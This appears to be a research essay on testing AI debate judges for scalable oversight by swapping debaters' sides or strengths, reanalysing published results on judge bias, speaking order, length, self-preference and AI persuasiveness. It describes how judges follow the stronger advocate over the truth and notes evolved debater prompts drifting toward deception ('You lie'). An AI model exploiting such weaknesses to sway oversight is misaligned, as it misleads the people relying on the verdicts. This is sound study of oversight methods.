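The order of texts on the page is easy to change if the debaters write simultaneously, because neither has seen the other's argument for that round. When they take turns, the second debater can answer what the first has just written and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues ran 290 such debates for each of six pairings of models. In every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won significantly more often than the 145 times expected by chance.

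The arguments in a sequential debate can't simply be reordered afterwards, because a reply would then come before the argument it answers. Carro and colleagues could only change which model opened. The models in their sequential debates also chose their own positions. When the two chose opposite positions, each kept its position in the second debate, so those pairs weren't side swaps.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously. This does not necessarily contradict Carro and colleagues, because accuracy is a poor way to detect an advantage for the second speaker. If the correct answer comes first in half the debates, the advantage hurts it in those debates and helps it in the rest. In the table above, an order bonus large enough to look like a serious skill gap lowers X's average win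 rate only from 73% to 69%.

With human judges, the advantage can instead go to the first speaker. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 63% accuracy when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, across 369 judgements. If the correct side spoke first in half the debates, the first speaker would win about six times in ten. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models discussed topics such as abortion and gun violence in all six possible orders. Who spoke first affected the attitudes the models expressed early on, but the difference had largely disappeared by the closing remarks.

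Speaking order may also interact with strength, so subtracting a fixed bonus may not be enough. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that settled on an answer by majority, without a separate judge. The strong model had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last, but this difference shrank as its lead in capability grew. The safest choice for a side-swap test is to have the debaters write simultaneously. If the tester wants to study debates with turns, they have to run each side assignment twice, once with each debater opening, which makes four debates per question before any reruns.

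### Length

A judge who likes long arguments will favour whichever debater writes more. This bias follows the debater when the sides are swapped, so it looks like skill. Khan and colleagues noticed the problem when they let debaters revise their arguments after criticism. The revised versions won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the revisions or the extra length had helped. They then ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Elo ratings rose markedly with length.

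Stating a word limit in the prompt isn't enough, because models differ in how well they keep to it. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words, generated three candidates for each argument they needed, and rejected any under 70 words or over 150. If too few passed, they used some of the rejected ones and cut those that were too long.

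Even this range lets one debater write twice as much as the other. A tester can check for any remaining effect of length by correlating the difference in length with the verdict, as *Reliability without Validity* does. A correlation doesn't prove bias, since the better debater may have more to say. Shortening the longer texts and asking for new verdicts would be a more direct check, but it might remove a good argument.

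### Judges that favour their own family

Suppose the city's judge belongs to the same model family as the stronger debater. In a strength swap, the tester replaces the weaker debater with the stronger model, and the verdict changes. The new debater may have argued better, or the judge may favor text like its own. A side swap can't separate these explanations, because both the debater's skill and the judge's bias toward it remain when it switches sides. The separate measurement of the skill gap doesn't help either if it uses the same judge.

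There is mixed evidence on how often judges favour their own model or model family. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its capabilities suggested, and speculated that family preference was the cause. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so leaving names out of a debate won't solve the problem. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families.

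Other results are much weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable advantage for a judge's own model. It also reviews an earlier experiment with 20 judges and pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own output and nine marked it down. In another experiment, on four families of open-weight models, models from the judge's own family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points. In an otherwise even debate, an 8.4-point increase in the win rate would look like a lead of about 59 Elo points. This is small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but it could decide a comparison between two closely matched ones.

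The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a third family or, if none is suitable, to compare several judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more often each judge preferred its own family than the other judges preferred that family, and found differences of +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama and −2.8% for Qwen. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. The paper therefore compares how often a judge picks its own bad answer with how often it picks an equally bad answer by an equally capable model.

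A strength swap can also avoid the problem of family preference if both debaters are copies of the same model and only the N in best-of-N sampling differs. Any family preference then helps both sides equally. The model that scores the samples still has to be chosen with care. Khan and colleagues selected arguments with the same model that later judged the debates, and a debater strengthened this way is fitted to that judge's preferences in particular.

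### What to report

A reader who wants to interpret or repeat a test needs to know:

- the models, settings and full prompts, including what the judge was asked to decide;
- the skill gap, with the questions and judge used to measure it;
- how the tester chose the contested questions, and how many questions, debates and verdicts there were;
- the count for each of the four outcomes, with undecided debates and concessions listed separately;
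- how often reruns changed the verdict under each assignment;
- how often the text shown first won and, if the debaters took turns, how often the second speaker won;
- the length of each debater's arguments and its correlation with the verdict;
- which model families the judge and debaters belong to, and whether a judge from another family reached the same result.

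## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If swapping the debaters' sides changes the verdict, an experimenter with an answer key can tell which verdict is wrong. The debates to look at are those in which the weaker debater defends the right answer, because a judge who favors the stronger debater will get them wrong.

Published win rates already contain information about these debates. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the stronger debater defends the correct answer, and b its accuracy when the weaker one does. The stronger debater wins a share a of the debates in which it is right and a share 1 − b of those in which it is wrong. Its side-averaged win rate is therefore w = (a + 1 − b)/2, which rearranges to

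a − b = 2w − 1

The right-hand side is also the lower bound on F_S, the share of pairs in which the stronger debater wins from both sides. When the right answer is known, it equals the drop in the judge's accuracy when the right answer moves from the stronger debater to the weaker one. Since a can't exceed 1, b is at most 2(1 − w). If the stronger debater wins 80% of its debates, the judge is right at most 40% of the time when the weaker debater has the right answer, which is worse than guessing at random.

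### Twenty debaters and 291 questions

Khan and colleagues ran their tournament in December 2023, with models that are now several generations old. The twenty debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some used best-of-N sampling, some revised their arguments after a critic model commented on them, and some did both.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of the annotators given 45 seconds to read the story answered correctly. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators considered the best distractor. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked quotes that matched the text as verified.

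The researchers ran a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players of similar standing in each round. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches, whereas pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190. In each match, two debaters argued over 291 questions and swapped positions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

Each debater had an overall Elo rating and separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. To predict a debate's outcome, one compares how the debater with the correct answer is rated for arguing correct answers with how its opponent is rated for arguing incorrect ones. If the two ratings are equal, the judge should find the right answer half the time.

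The advantage of defending the correct answer was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, a setup called self-play, as opposed to the tournament's cross-play. The judge's accuracy in self-play rose with the debater's overall rating, and the paper's title refers to this result.

In self-play, though, both sides get stronger together. The city has one strong model and one weak one, and it needs to know what happens when the weak one is right. Showing that the advantage of arguing the correct side grows with skill doesn't answer that question. The stronger debater may gain 200 points when it is right and 100 when it is wrong, and those 100 points still count against a weak opponent that has the right answer.

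### Reading the match results as side-swap tests

Khan and colleagues did not count flips, but they list a win rate for every match, so the bound can be applied to their data if those rates are averages over both assignments of positions. Their description of the tournament implies that they are, and the win rates are consistent with that. In one match a debater won 0.181 of the time. There were 291 questions, and no number of wins out of 291 or 582 gives 0.181 after rounding, but 211 out of 1,164 does. That total is four verdicts per question, because each of the two assignments was read in two orders.

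GPT-4-Turbo judged all 40 matches as they took place. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts. The table gives the stronger debater's win rate in five matches and, in brackets, the smallest share of pairs it could have won from both sides. The bracketed figures are calculated from the win rates and don't appear in the paper.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
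|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-1 | 86.5% (73%) | 78.7% (57%) | 70.5% (41%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4, 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-2 | 82.9% (66%) | 75.7% (51%) | 71.0% (42%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% (64%) | 74.7% (49%) | 69.6% (39%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-1 | 77.4% (55%) | 72.8% (46%) | 64.3% (29%) |
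| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 53.5% (7%) | 56.9% (14%) | 54.9% (10%) |

In the third row, where GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the verdict followed the stronger debater in at least 64% of pairs, and the judge was wrong once in each of those pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo defended the right answer, the judge picked it at most 36% of the time. The 36% figure assumes that the judge was always correct when GPT-4-Turbo defended the right answer. If the judge's accuracy in those debates was 95%, its accuracy when GPT-3.5-Turbo defended the right answer was 31%.

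The fourth row is the one I would show to somebody who thinks that this is only about clever models beating stupid ones.

Both debaters are GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the only difference is that one submitted the best of 16 attempts. That debater won from both sides in at least 55% of pairs judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

Most matches were much closer, because a Swiss tournament pairs debaters with similar records. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the stronger debater won less than 60% of the time in 29 of the 40 matches. The lower bound on the flip rate averages 19% over all 40 matches. In the last row of the table, the true flip rate could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

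### Why the most accurate judge can follow the debater most

In self-play, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges for every debater. In the first four rows of the table, its verdicts also depended more on the debater than the other judges' verdicts did, and its win rates were the furthest from even in 28 of the 40 matches. Both results can have the same cause, although they look contradictory.

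In this invented example, a strong debater has a rating of 300 when arguing for the correct answer and 150 when arguing for an incorrect one. A weak debater's ratings are 50 and 0. These ratings apply to one judge. A second judge responds twice as strongly to any difference between arguments, which doubles all the rating gaps. The percentages are calculated with the Elo formula.

| Debate | Lead of the correct side, in Elo points | Accuracy of the less sensitive judge | Accuracy of the more sensitive judge |
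|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong | 150 | 70% | 85% |
| Weak against weak | 50 | 57% | 64% |
| Strong debater right, weak one wrong | 300 | 85% | 97% |
| Weak debater right, strong one wrong | −100 | 36% | 24% |

The more sensitive judge does better in three of the four debates and worse in the last because it responds more to differences between the two texts. When the debaters are equally skilled, the main difference is that one is arguing for the truth, so sensitivity helps. It hurts when the wrong side has a much better advocate. The less sensitive judge is partly guessing, which protects it a little from the better advocate but makes it less accurate in the other three debates.

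Khan and colleagues similarly report that their strong judges spread the debaters' ratings over a wider range, which they attribute to those judges being better at recognizing good arguments. So a low flip rate alone is not a reason to prefer a judge, and a council that chose GPT-3.5-Turbo on these figures would probably be choosing a noisy judge.

Another possible cause is that best-of-N sampling had fitted many debaters to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Only the match between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 involved no selection or revision. GPT-4-Turbo won 58.2% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 60.7% when Claude 2.1 judged, which reverses the usual order of the two judges. A 2.5-point gap in one match is weak evidence, but some of the dependence on the debater shown in the table may come from how the researchers strengthened their debaters.

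### What gives the correct side its advantage

In QuALITY debates, much of the advantage of arguing for the right answer seems to come from the quotes, so it may not carry over to questions without an answer key. Khan and colleagues tested debates with quotes only, with arguments only, and with both. Accuracy was highest with quotes only and lowest with arguments only, since without quotes a debater with the wrong answer can make up claims that the judge can't check against the story. The researchers say their results are limited to debates with verified evidence.

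The researchers also altered finished transcripts for 150 questions. In some, they changed one debater's verified quotes to unverified ones and asked for a new verdict. This is close to a strength swap, because the positions stay fixed and only one side's evidence gets weaker. With the first judge prompts, accuracy hardly changed because the judge gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were unverified and low when the right side's were. The judge was following the new prompt, which made its verdict depend on how well each side could document its case.

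The fault behind the 64% lies in the pairing of the debaters at least as much as in the judge. GPT-4-Turbo quoted mostly real passages, while GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more of its quotes, so a judge that trusted GPT-4-Turbo more was partly applying a sensible rule about evidence. Such a judge would still have gone wrong whenever GPT-3.5-Turbo held the right answer and quoted badly. The council would get the same wrong verdict whether the fault lay with the pairing or the judge.

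Consultancy is the extreme case of an unequal match, because it has only one debater. A single model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge may ask it questions. Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, the opposite of what happened in self-play. Optimisation improved consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right, possibly because models trained to be honest already defend correct answers well and have more room to improve at defending incorrect ones. With the strongest debaters and model judges, judge accuracy was 54% for consultancy, 22 points below debate.

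So greater persuasive strength raised accuracy when an equally strong opponent could reply, and lowered it when nobody could. An unequal debate lies between these two cases. A full strength-swap test could directly measure how wide the gap in strength must be before accuracy starts to fall, by keeping the correct side's debater fixed and strengthening the other.

### Other tasks, other debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* repeated the cross-play measurements on a wider set of tasks. Some were extractive, meaning that only the debaters could read the source text. Others, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, were closed, meaning that they had no source text. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. They wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them.

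All five had a higher rating when they defended the correct answer. But there was no clear sign that this advantage grew with skill, as it had for Khan and colleagues. It increased slightly on extractive tasks and showed less of a trend on closed ones. Stronger debaters led to higher accuracy in self-play on extractive tasks, though by a modest amount. On closed tasks the debaters differed less, both in their ratings and in how accurate the judge was after hearing them. (The ratings can't be compared with those of Khan and colleagues point for point, because the formula divides by 500 instead of 400. A lead of 400 points here means odds of about 6 to 1.)

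The test was small, with 512 sampled pairings split equally among the datasets. Five debaters form ten pairs, so each pair had about 51 debates, and fewer once the results are split by type of task. A trend of the size that Khan and colleagues found might not have been visible on every task. Still, the paper suggests that the earlier finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY, and a smaller replication supports this. It used seven debaters and four judges on school arithmetic problems, each with a correct solution and a generated wrong one, and found no positive relationship between debater persuasiveness and judge accuracy.

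The result for best-of-4 sampling is the most relevant to the city. The sampling raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, but when both sides used it, the judge's accuracy did not rise significantly. In the two-quantity model, the extra sampling added to the skill gap d but had no measurable effect on the position advantage of the right answer. If only one side had used it, the judge would have been more likely to pick that side, whether or not its answer was right.

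On closed tasks, where no text is hidden from the judge, it may also give the same verdict after a side swap because it can work out the answer itself and ignore both debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 was more accurate on these tasks when it answered alone than after a debate between copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had met the same problem in early trials, where GPT-4 judged GPT-4 debaters on ten benchmarks and did worse with debate on nine of them. Only a comparison with the judge's answers without a debate would reveal this problem.

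The paper also examines 24 debates on closed tasks that the judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles. The judge made a logical error in eleven of those, and the honest side debated poorly in the other. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Pairing well-matched debaters therefore doesn't help if the judge can't follow a correct rebuttal.

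The researchers also sorted debates by which answer the debating model would have given if asked directly. It would have chosen the correct one on 88% of extractive and 84% of closed questions. Judges were less accurate on the rest, where the copy of the model arguing for the correct answer would have chosen the other one. Part of this drop may be due to question difficulty rather than advocacy, since questions that a strong model gets wrong are presumably harder for the judge too. The drop was smaller than with a single advocate that chose its own answer, so having an opponent helped even when it argued for an answer it would not have chosen.

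### Debaters bred to persuade

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (October 2025) varied debater strength only by changing a short strategy prompt. Every debater in a given run used the same Qwen 2.5 model. The researchers began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), emotional appeal and deception ("You lie"). In each of 20 generations, debaters using the prompts competed on QuALITY questions, and the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. For one family, inept persuasion, they instead kept the worst performers as a control.

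In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, a strategy's rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on test questions (r = 0.892). This supports the finding of Khan and colleagues with a newer model and a cleaner way of varying strength. But the correlation covers all seven families, including the one bred to argue badly. That family widens the range of ratings and could produce much of the correlation, even if accuracy varied little among the good debaters. Ten questions is also a very small sample.

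In a run with the same model and 100 questions, the rationality family of prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. A judge who rewards prompts descended from "You lie" is rewarding something that works for either answer, which would show up as debater-following in a side swap. The paper concludes that persuasion shouldn't be the only training objective, since it can encourage deception.

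It mainly compared prompts selected for winning with prompts selected, in pairs, for helping the judge find the correct answer. Those selected for winning usually lost less accuracy between training and test questions, by up to 13.94%, and often did as well or better on the test questions. The exceptions include the 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions, where selection for truth did slightly better. These results are mildly encouraging for training debaters without an answer key, at least on reading comprehension with one family of models.

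The design would also have made an excellent side-swap test. Each match had four versions, so that each debater argued both the correct and the incorrect side, speaking first and second on each. But the researchers decided the winner by adding up the judge's log-probabilities over all four versions, so a strategy that wins narrowly from both sides can get the same total as one that wins overwhelmingly from the correct side and loses from the incorrect one.

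### When a debater gives up

All of these experiments used models that their developers had trained to be honest, and such models are often bad at defending what they take to be false. Khan and colleagues call this self-defeating behaviour. A debater assigned the wrong answer may admit that the other side is right or point out the error in its own solution, even when instructed not to concede. Debaters concede far more often when assigned the wrong answer than when assigned the right one.

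Concessions can make a judge look steady, as described earlier, and they also raise its accuracy, even when debaters concede only some of the time. For example, a judge with no discernment might pick the stronger debater unless that debater concedes. If debaters concede in 30% of the debates in which they have the wrong answer and never when they have the right one, this judge is right every time the stronger debater is right, and 30% of the time when the weaker one is. Averaged over the two assignments, its accuracy is 65%, and its verdicts follow the position in 30% of pairs. If the debaters stopped conceding, its accuracy would fall to 50% and no pairs would follow the position.

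How often debaters concede depends on the questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and on mathematical problems, a convincing case for the wrong answer can be very hard to build, and Khan and colleagues could not stop the concessions by changing the prompt. Partly for this reason, they chose QuALITY, whose long stories contain passages that seem to support the wrong answer, so the debater assigned that answer can quote the text honestly.

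Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt also led to concessions on another 3% of all questions. Asking debaters to revise after criticism made concessions more common, because the critic sometimes demanded evidence that a debater defending the wrong answer didn't have. It helped to repeat the assigned answer, tell the debater that it could ignore parts of the critique, and start the exchange with a message in which the model confirmed which answer it would defend. The researchers also recommend using the debaters' Elo ratings instead of the judge's accuracy to improve prompts, because a concession raises accuracy but lowers the rating of the debater who concedes.

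Concession also complicates the claim that truth is easier to argue for, because part of the gap between correct and incorrect ratings may come from the models' training. The gap could shrink with a debater that lies willingly. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests repeating its experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Concession probably doesn't explain why the advantage grew with best-of-N sampling, though. The scoring model keeps the most persuasive of the N arguments, and an argument that concedes is unlikely to be chosen, so more sampling should mean fewer concessions.

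In a side-swap test, a tester can correct for concessions by leaving out any pair in which a debater conceded, but this tilts the sample towards close questions and raises the flip rate. Debaters concede most on lopsided questions, where the same position would often have won both debates anyway. The tester can report the flip rate with and without the conceded pairs. If the two rates differ a lot, much of the judge's apparent steadiness comes from debaters who stopped arguing.

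## Experiments and tournaments on contested questions

Of the experiments without an answer key, Carro and colleagues' 2025 study is the closest to the city's situation. It used moral dilemmas and disputed opinions to test whether models argue better for what they already believe. In the simultaneous debates, every pair of models also swapped sides. The study doesn't report how often the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

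### Four models and 145 questions

The researchers started with 300 questions. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions, and 50 from a collection of moral and causal dilemmas used in cognitive science. The other 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

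Before any debate, the researchers asked each model for its stance on each question five times and took the most common answer as its belief. They concede that this is a weak measure of belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one that any of the four models answered inconsistently, which left 145.

This filter probably makes the verdicts look steadier than they would be on the city's question. If four models never change their answers to a question, one stance is likely to be much easier to defend. One of the remaining questions is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and another is whether a doctor should physically castrate a sex offender for the police. Neither has an answer key, but few people would find the first one hard.

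Each pair of models debated all 145 questions, with three turns per debater and about 200 words per turn. The debaters' prompts described the judge as a person with an outlook chosen to clash with a model's beliefs, such as someone vindictive who is drawn to vigilante justice. The real judge had no such persona, only instructions to stay objective. Some debaters may therefore have tailored their arguments to the persona, and a model that adapts more to its audience could have lost debates as a result.

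### How often the verdict survived

The table gives the win rates from the simultaneous debates, averaged over both assignments of positions and both reading orders. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the bound 2w − 1 to these rates.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Smallest share of pairs it won from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 60% |
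| GPT-o3 | GPT-4o | 69% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 12% |

The last column shows the stronger debater's surplus of double wins. It averages 28%, so at least 28% of all pairs flipped. Chance can't explain this surplus, because it would give both debaters about the same number of double wins.

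Carro and colleagues also report how often the judge picked the same stance on a question across all 24 verdicts. The average was 84.5%, and they conclude that the judge's decisions were "only minimally affected by variation in debater identity or argumentative style". This average is consistent with the table because the lowest possible score is 50%, which a judge would get by always siding with one debater in each pair and so picking each stance half the time. A score of 84.5% is about two thirds of the way from there to perfect consistency.

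The consistency figure also implies that at most 31% of pairs flipped. On average, the stance that won fewer of a question's 24 verdicts won 15.5% of them. Each stance wins one of the two verdicts in a flipped pair, so a 31% flip rate would account for all of the less successful stance's wins.

On these figures, the same position won both debates in 69% to 72% of pairs. Nearly all the disagreement among the 24 verdicts came from stronger debaters winning from both sides. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the debater's identity hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal between GPT-o3 and Gemini, though little between closely matched models.

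The floor and the ceiling are suspiciously close. They imply that either the weaker debater or the minority stance won both debates in at most 1.4% of pairs. A model judge would normally produce more stray results than that, so the researchers may not have calculated one of the figures the way they describe. The floor is safer because it depends only on the win rates. The paper's Elo ratings, which count a tie as half a win, give almost the same floor (29%).

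The researchers also ran consultancies, which give some idea of how far the judge weighed the arguments. Each of the four models argued for each stance once, and the judge picked the same stance in 77.7% of these eight sessions on average. Suppose it always agreed when the consultant argued for its usual choice. To reach 77.7% overall, it must then have kept to that choice in 55% of the sessions in which the only advocate argued against it. (Eight coin tosses would show 64% agreement on average, so some of this is luck.)

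The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. They didn't ask the judge for its own answers without a debate, which would have taken one short prompt per question.

### Debaters with beliefs of their own

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed, but by varying amounts. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3 were almost equally persuasive when each defended its own belief, but Claude lost much more when it argued against its belief. GPT-o3's overall lead over Claude came mostly from those debates. A single figure for the skill gap between the two would therefore be misleading, because the gap depends on which positions they defend.

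In an invented example of how this affects a side swap, the judge has no view of its own and the arguments for X and Y are equally good. Both models have a strength of 1 on the log-odds scale when they defend their own belief. When they argue against it, the stronger model's strength drops to 0.5 and the weaker model's to −0.5.

| What the models believe | X wins if the stronger model defends it | X wins if the weaker model defends it | Position advantage of X |
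|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe X | 82% | 62% | 1 |
| The stronger believes X, the weaker Y | 50% | 27% | −0.5 |
| The stronger believes Y, the weaker X | 73% | 50% | 0.5 |

In the top row, X wins both debates in about half of all pairs, and Y wins both in 7%. X's advantage comes entirely from the debaters' shared belief.

When the models disagree, most of the effect cancels out. The remainder favours the position the weaker model believes, because that model's performance drops more when it has to argue for the other position.

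Shared beliefs are probably common. Carro and colleagues sorted their questions by the moral norms in conflict and found, for example, that the models consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. The four models came from three companies, so a tester can't assume that models from separate developers will disagree. It would be better to ask each debater for its own view several times before the test, as the researchers did, and to report the flip rate separately for questions on which the debaters agree and questions on which they differ.

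Letting the debaters choose their positions would make the verdicts harder to interpret. When the researchers tried this in the sequential debates, the models often abandoned their own belief for the stance that the judge, as described to them, seemed to favour. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. When a debater chooses its side this way, the verdict also reflects its guess about the judge.

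The debating models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs, though they apparently wrote worse arguments for those beliefs. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one in line with its belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

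Carro and colleagues offer a tentative explanation from psychology. Lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, which a reader may take for quality. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. If all four debaters and Claude 3.5 Haiku favour X, every debater will do better when defending X, even if it writes a better case for Y. Nobody measured the judge's beliefs, so the experiment can't distinguish a debater that argues better for its own belief from a judge that already agrees with it. GPT-5-chat's ratings don't settle the question either, since they come from a different judge reading single arguments outside a debate.

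Questions on which the two debaters disagree would help test whether the judge's leaning explains why models do better when arguing for their own beliefs. The judge can agree with only one debater at a time, so if each model still does better when arguing for its own belief, the judge's leaning can't be the reason on every question.

### Ranking debaters and testing verdicts

Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark ranks debaters, as Carro and colleagues did, but on a larger scale. In June 2026 it contained 1,569 side-swapped matchups, or 3,138 debates. It summarises the results as Bradley-Terry ratings, which again count a matchup as a draw between the models if the same position wins both debates. Sorting the same matchups into the four possible outcomes would test the verdicts instead. If the verdict flipped in 42% of them, as in the earlier illustration, 1,569 pairs would be enough to detect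 a surplus of about 4.6 percentage points in double wins for the stronger debater. This assumes that the pairs are independent, an assumption that repeated use of the same motions would weaken.

A published ranking can give some idea of how much the choice of advocate matters. If the ratings come from win rates averaged over both sides, a lead of 50 Elo points implies that the stronger model won from both sides in at least 14% of pairs. The minimum is 28% for a lead of 100 points and 52% for 200. If a council picks the top model on a leaderboard to argue for the charge and a model 200 points lower to argue against it, the council should expect the better advocate to decide at least half of the pairs. This holds only if the council's judge and questions resemble the benchmark's.

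The skill gap also has to be measured in the same debate format as the swap. In the simultaneous debates of Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o was 53 Elo points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in the sequential ones it was six points behind. A tester who used the gap from the wrong format could easily misjudge which model was the stronger debater and then be surprised by the stronger model's double wins.

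### Models against people

The council could have a person argue against the charge and a model argue for it. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, compete against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged its anonymised transcript. The model won 51.2% of the time.

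The model's record is near even, but the margin of error is wide. If each debate counts as one observation, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, or from 60 Elo points behind the average opponent to nearly 80 ahead. The opponents also varied in skill. The model came sixth of 21 on mean performance score, behind five of the people and ahead of 15. A near-even record against the whole group therefore doesn't mean that the model would be evenly matched with any particular opponent, and an average of five debates per person is too few to measure each gap.

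A win rate this close to one half also reveals almost nothing about how many verdicts would survive a side swap.

In the raters' detailed scores, the model generally did better than the human debaters on presentation (clarity, confidence and formality) and about equally well on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. A judge who rewards presentation will tend to favor the same debater whichever side that debater argues. These raters don't seem to have rewarded presentation heavily, since the model didn't win clearly more than half of its debates. The margin of error is so wide, though, that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

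A side swap is harder to run with people than with models. A model can start the second debate with no memory of the first, while a human debater has just heard an opponent make the best case for the side they are about to take. They may also have grown attached to the side they defended. The tester can wait a few weeks between debates or bring in a second person of similar ability. Using a second person adds the difference between the two people to the result, so it requires more debaters.

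### A strength swap with human readers

The best evidence about the skill gap for current or nearly current models comes from one-sided conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders on ten British policy stances. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

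The study was effectively a strength swap, with human judges and contested questions, because it changed the persuader while holding the position fixed. It wasn't a side swap, since there was no opponent and every persuader argued for the same side of an issue. The elite debaters had even voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively.

Ordinary participants recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points. The elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, raised it by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The gap between AI and the elite debaters was larger than the gap between those debaters and ordinary people. The debaters were not significantly more persuasive after eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

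Hackenburg and colleagues also counted conversions, which are easier to compare with verdicts than points on an agreement scale. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The estimated difference between AI and humans was 16.5 percentage points, so at least about one in six of these initial opponents would have reached a different verdict if the other kind of persuader had made the case.

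On the log-odds scale, the difference between 48% and those human figures is 0.6 to 1.1, or roughly 100 to 190 Elo points. The conversion is rough because it covers only initial opponents and because a rating normally describes a contest between two debaters. It suggests a skill gap up to about as large as the 199 points between GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap could be smaller in a real debate, because the human debater could answer the AI's claims, or larger, because the AI could also answer theirs.

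### Where the extra strength came from

The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

A word limit and a delay between messages can bring a person and a model close to an even match, at least with readers like these, which is useful for a side-swap test. The same limits also let the tester vary one model's strength without replacing it. Removing them raised agreement by 4.2 points, about as much as the difference between the AI and the best human group. Models followed the length instructions only loosely, so the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the average length right.

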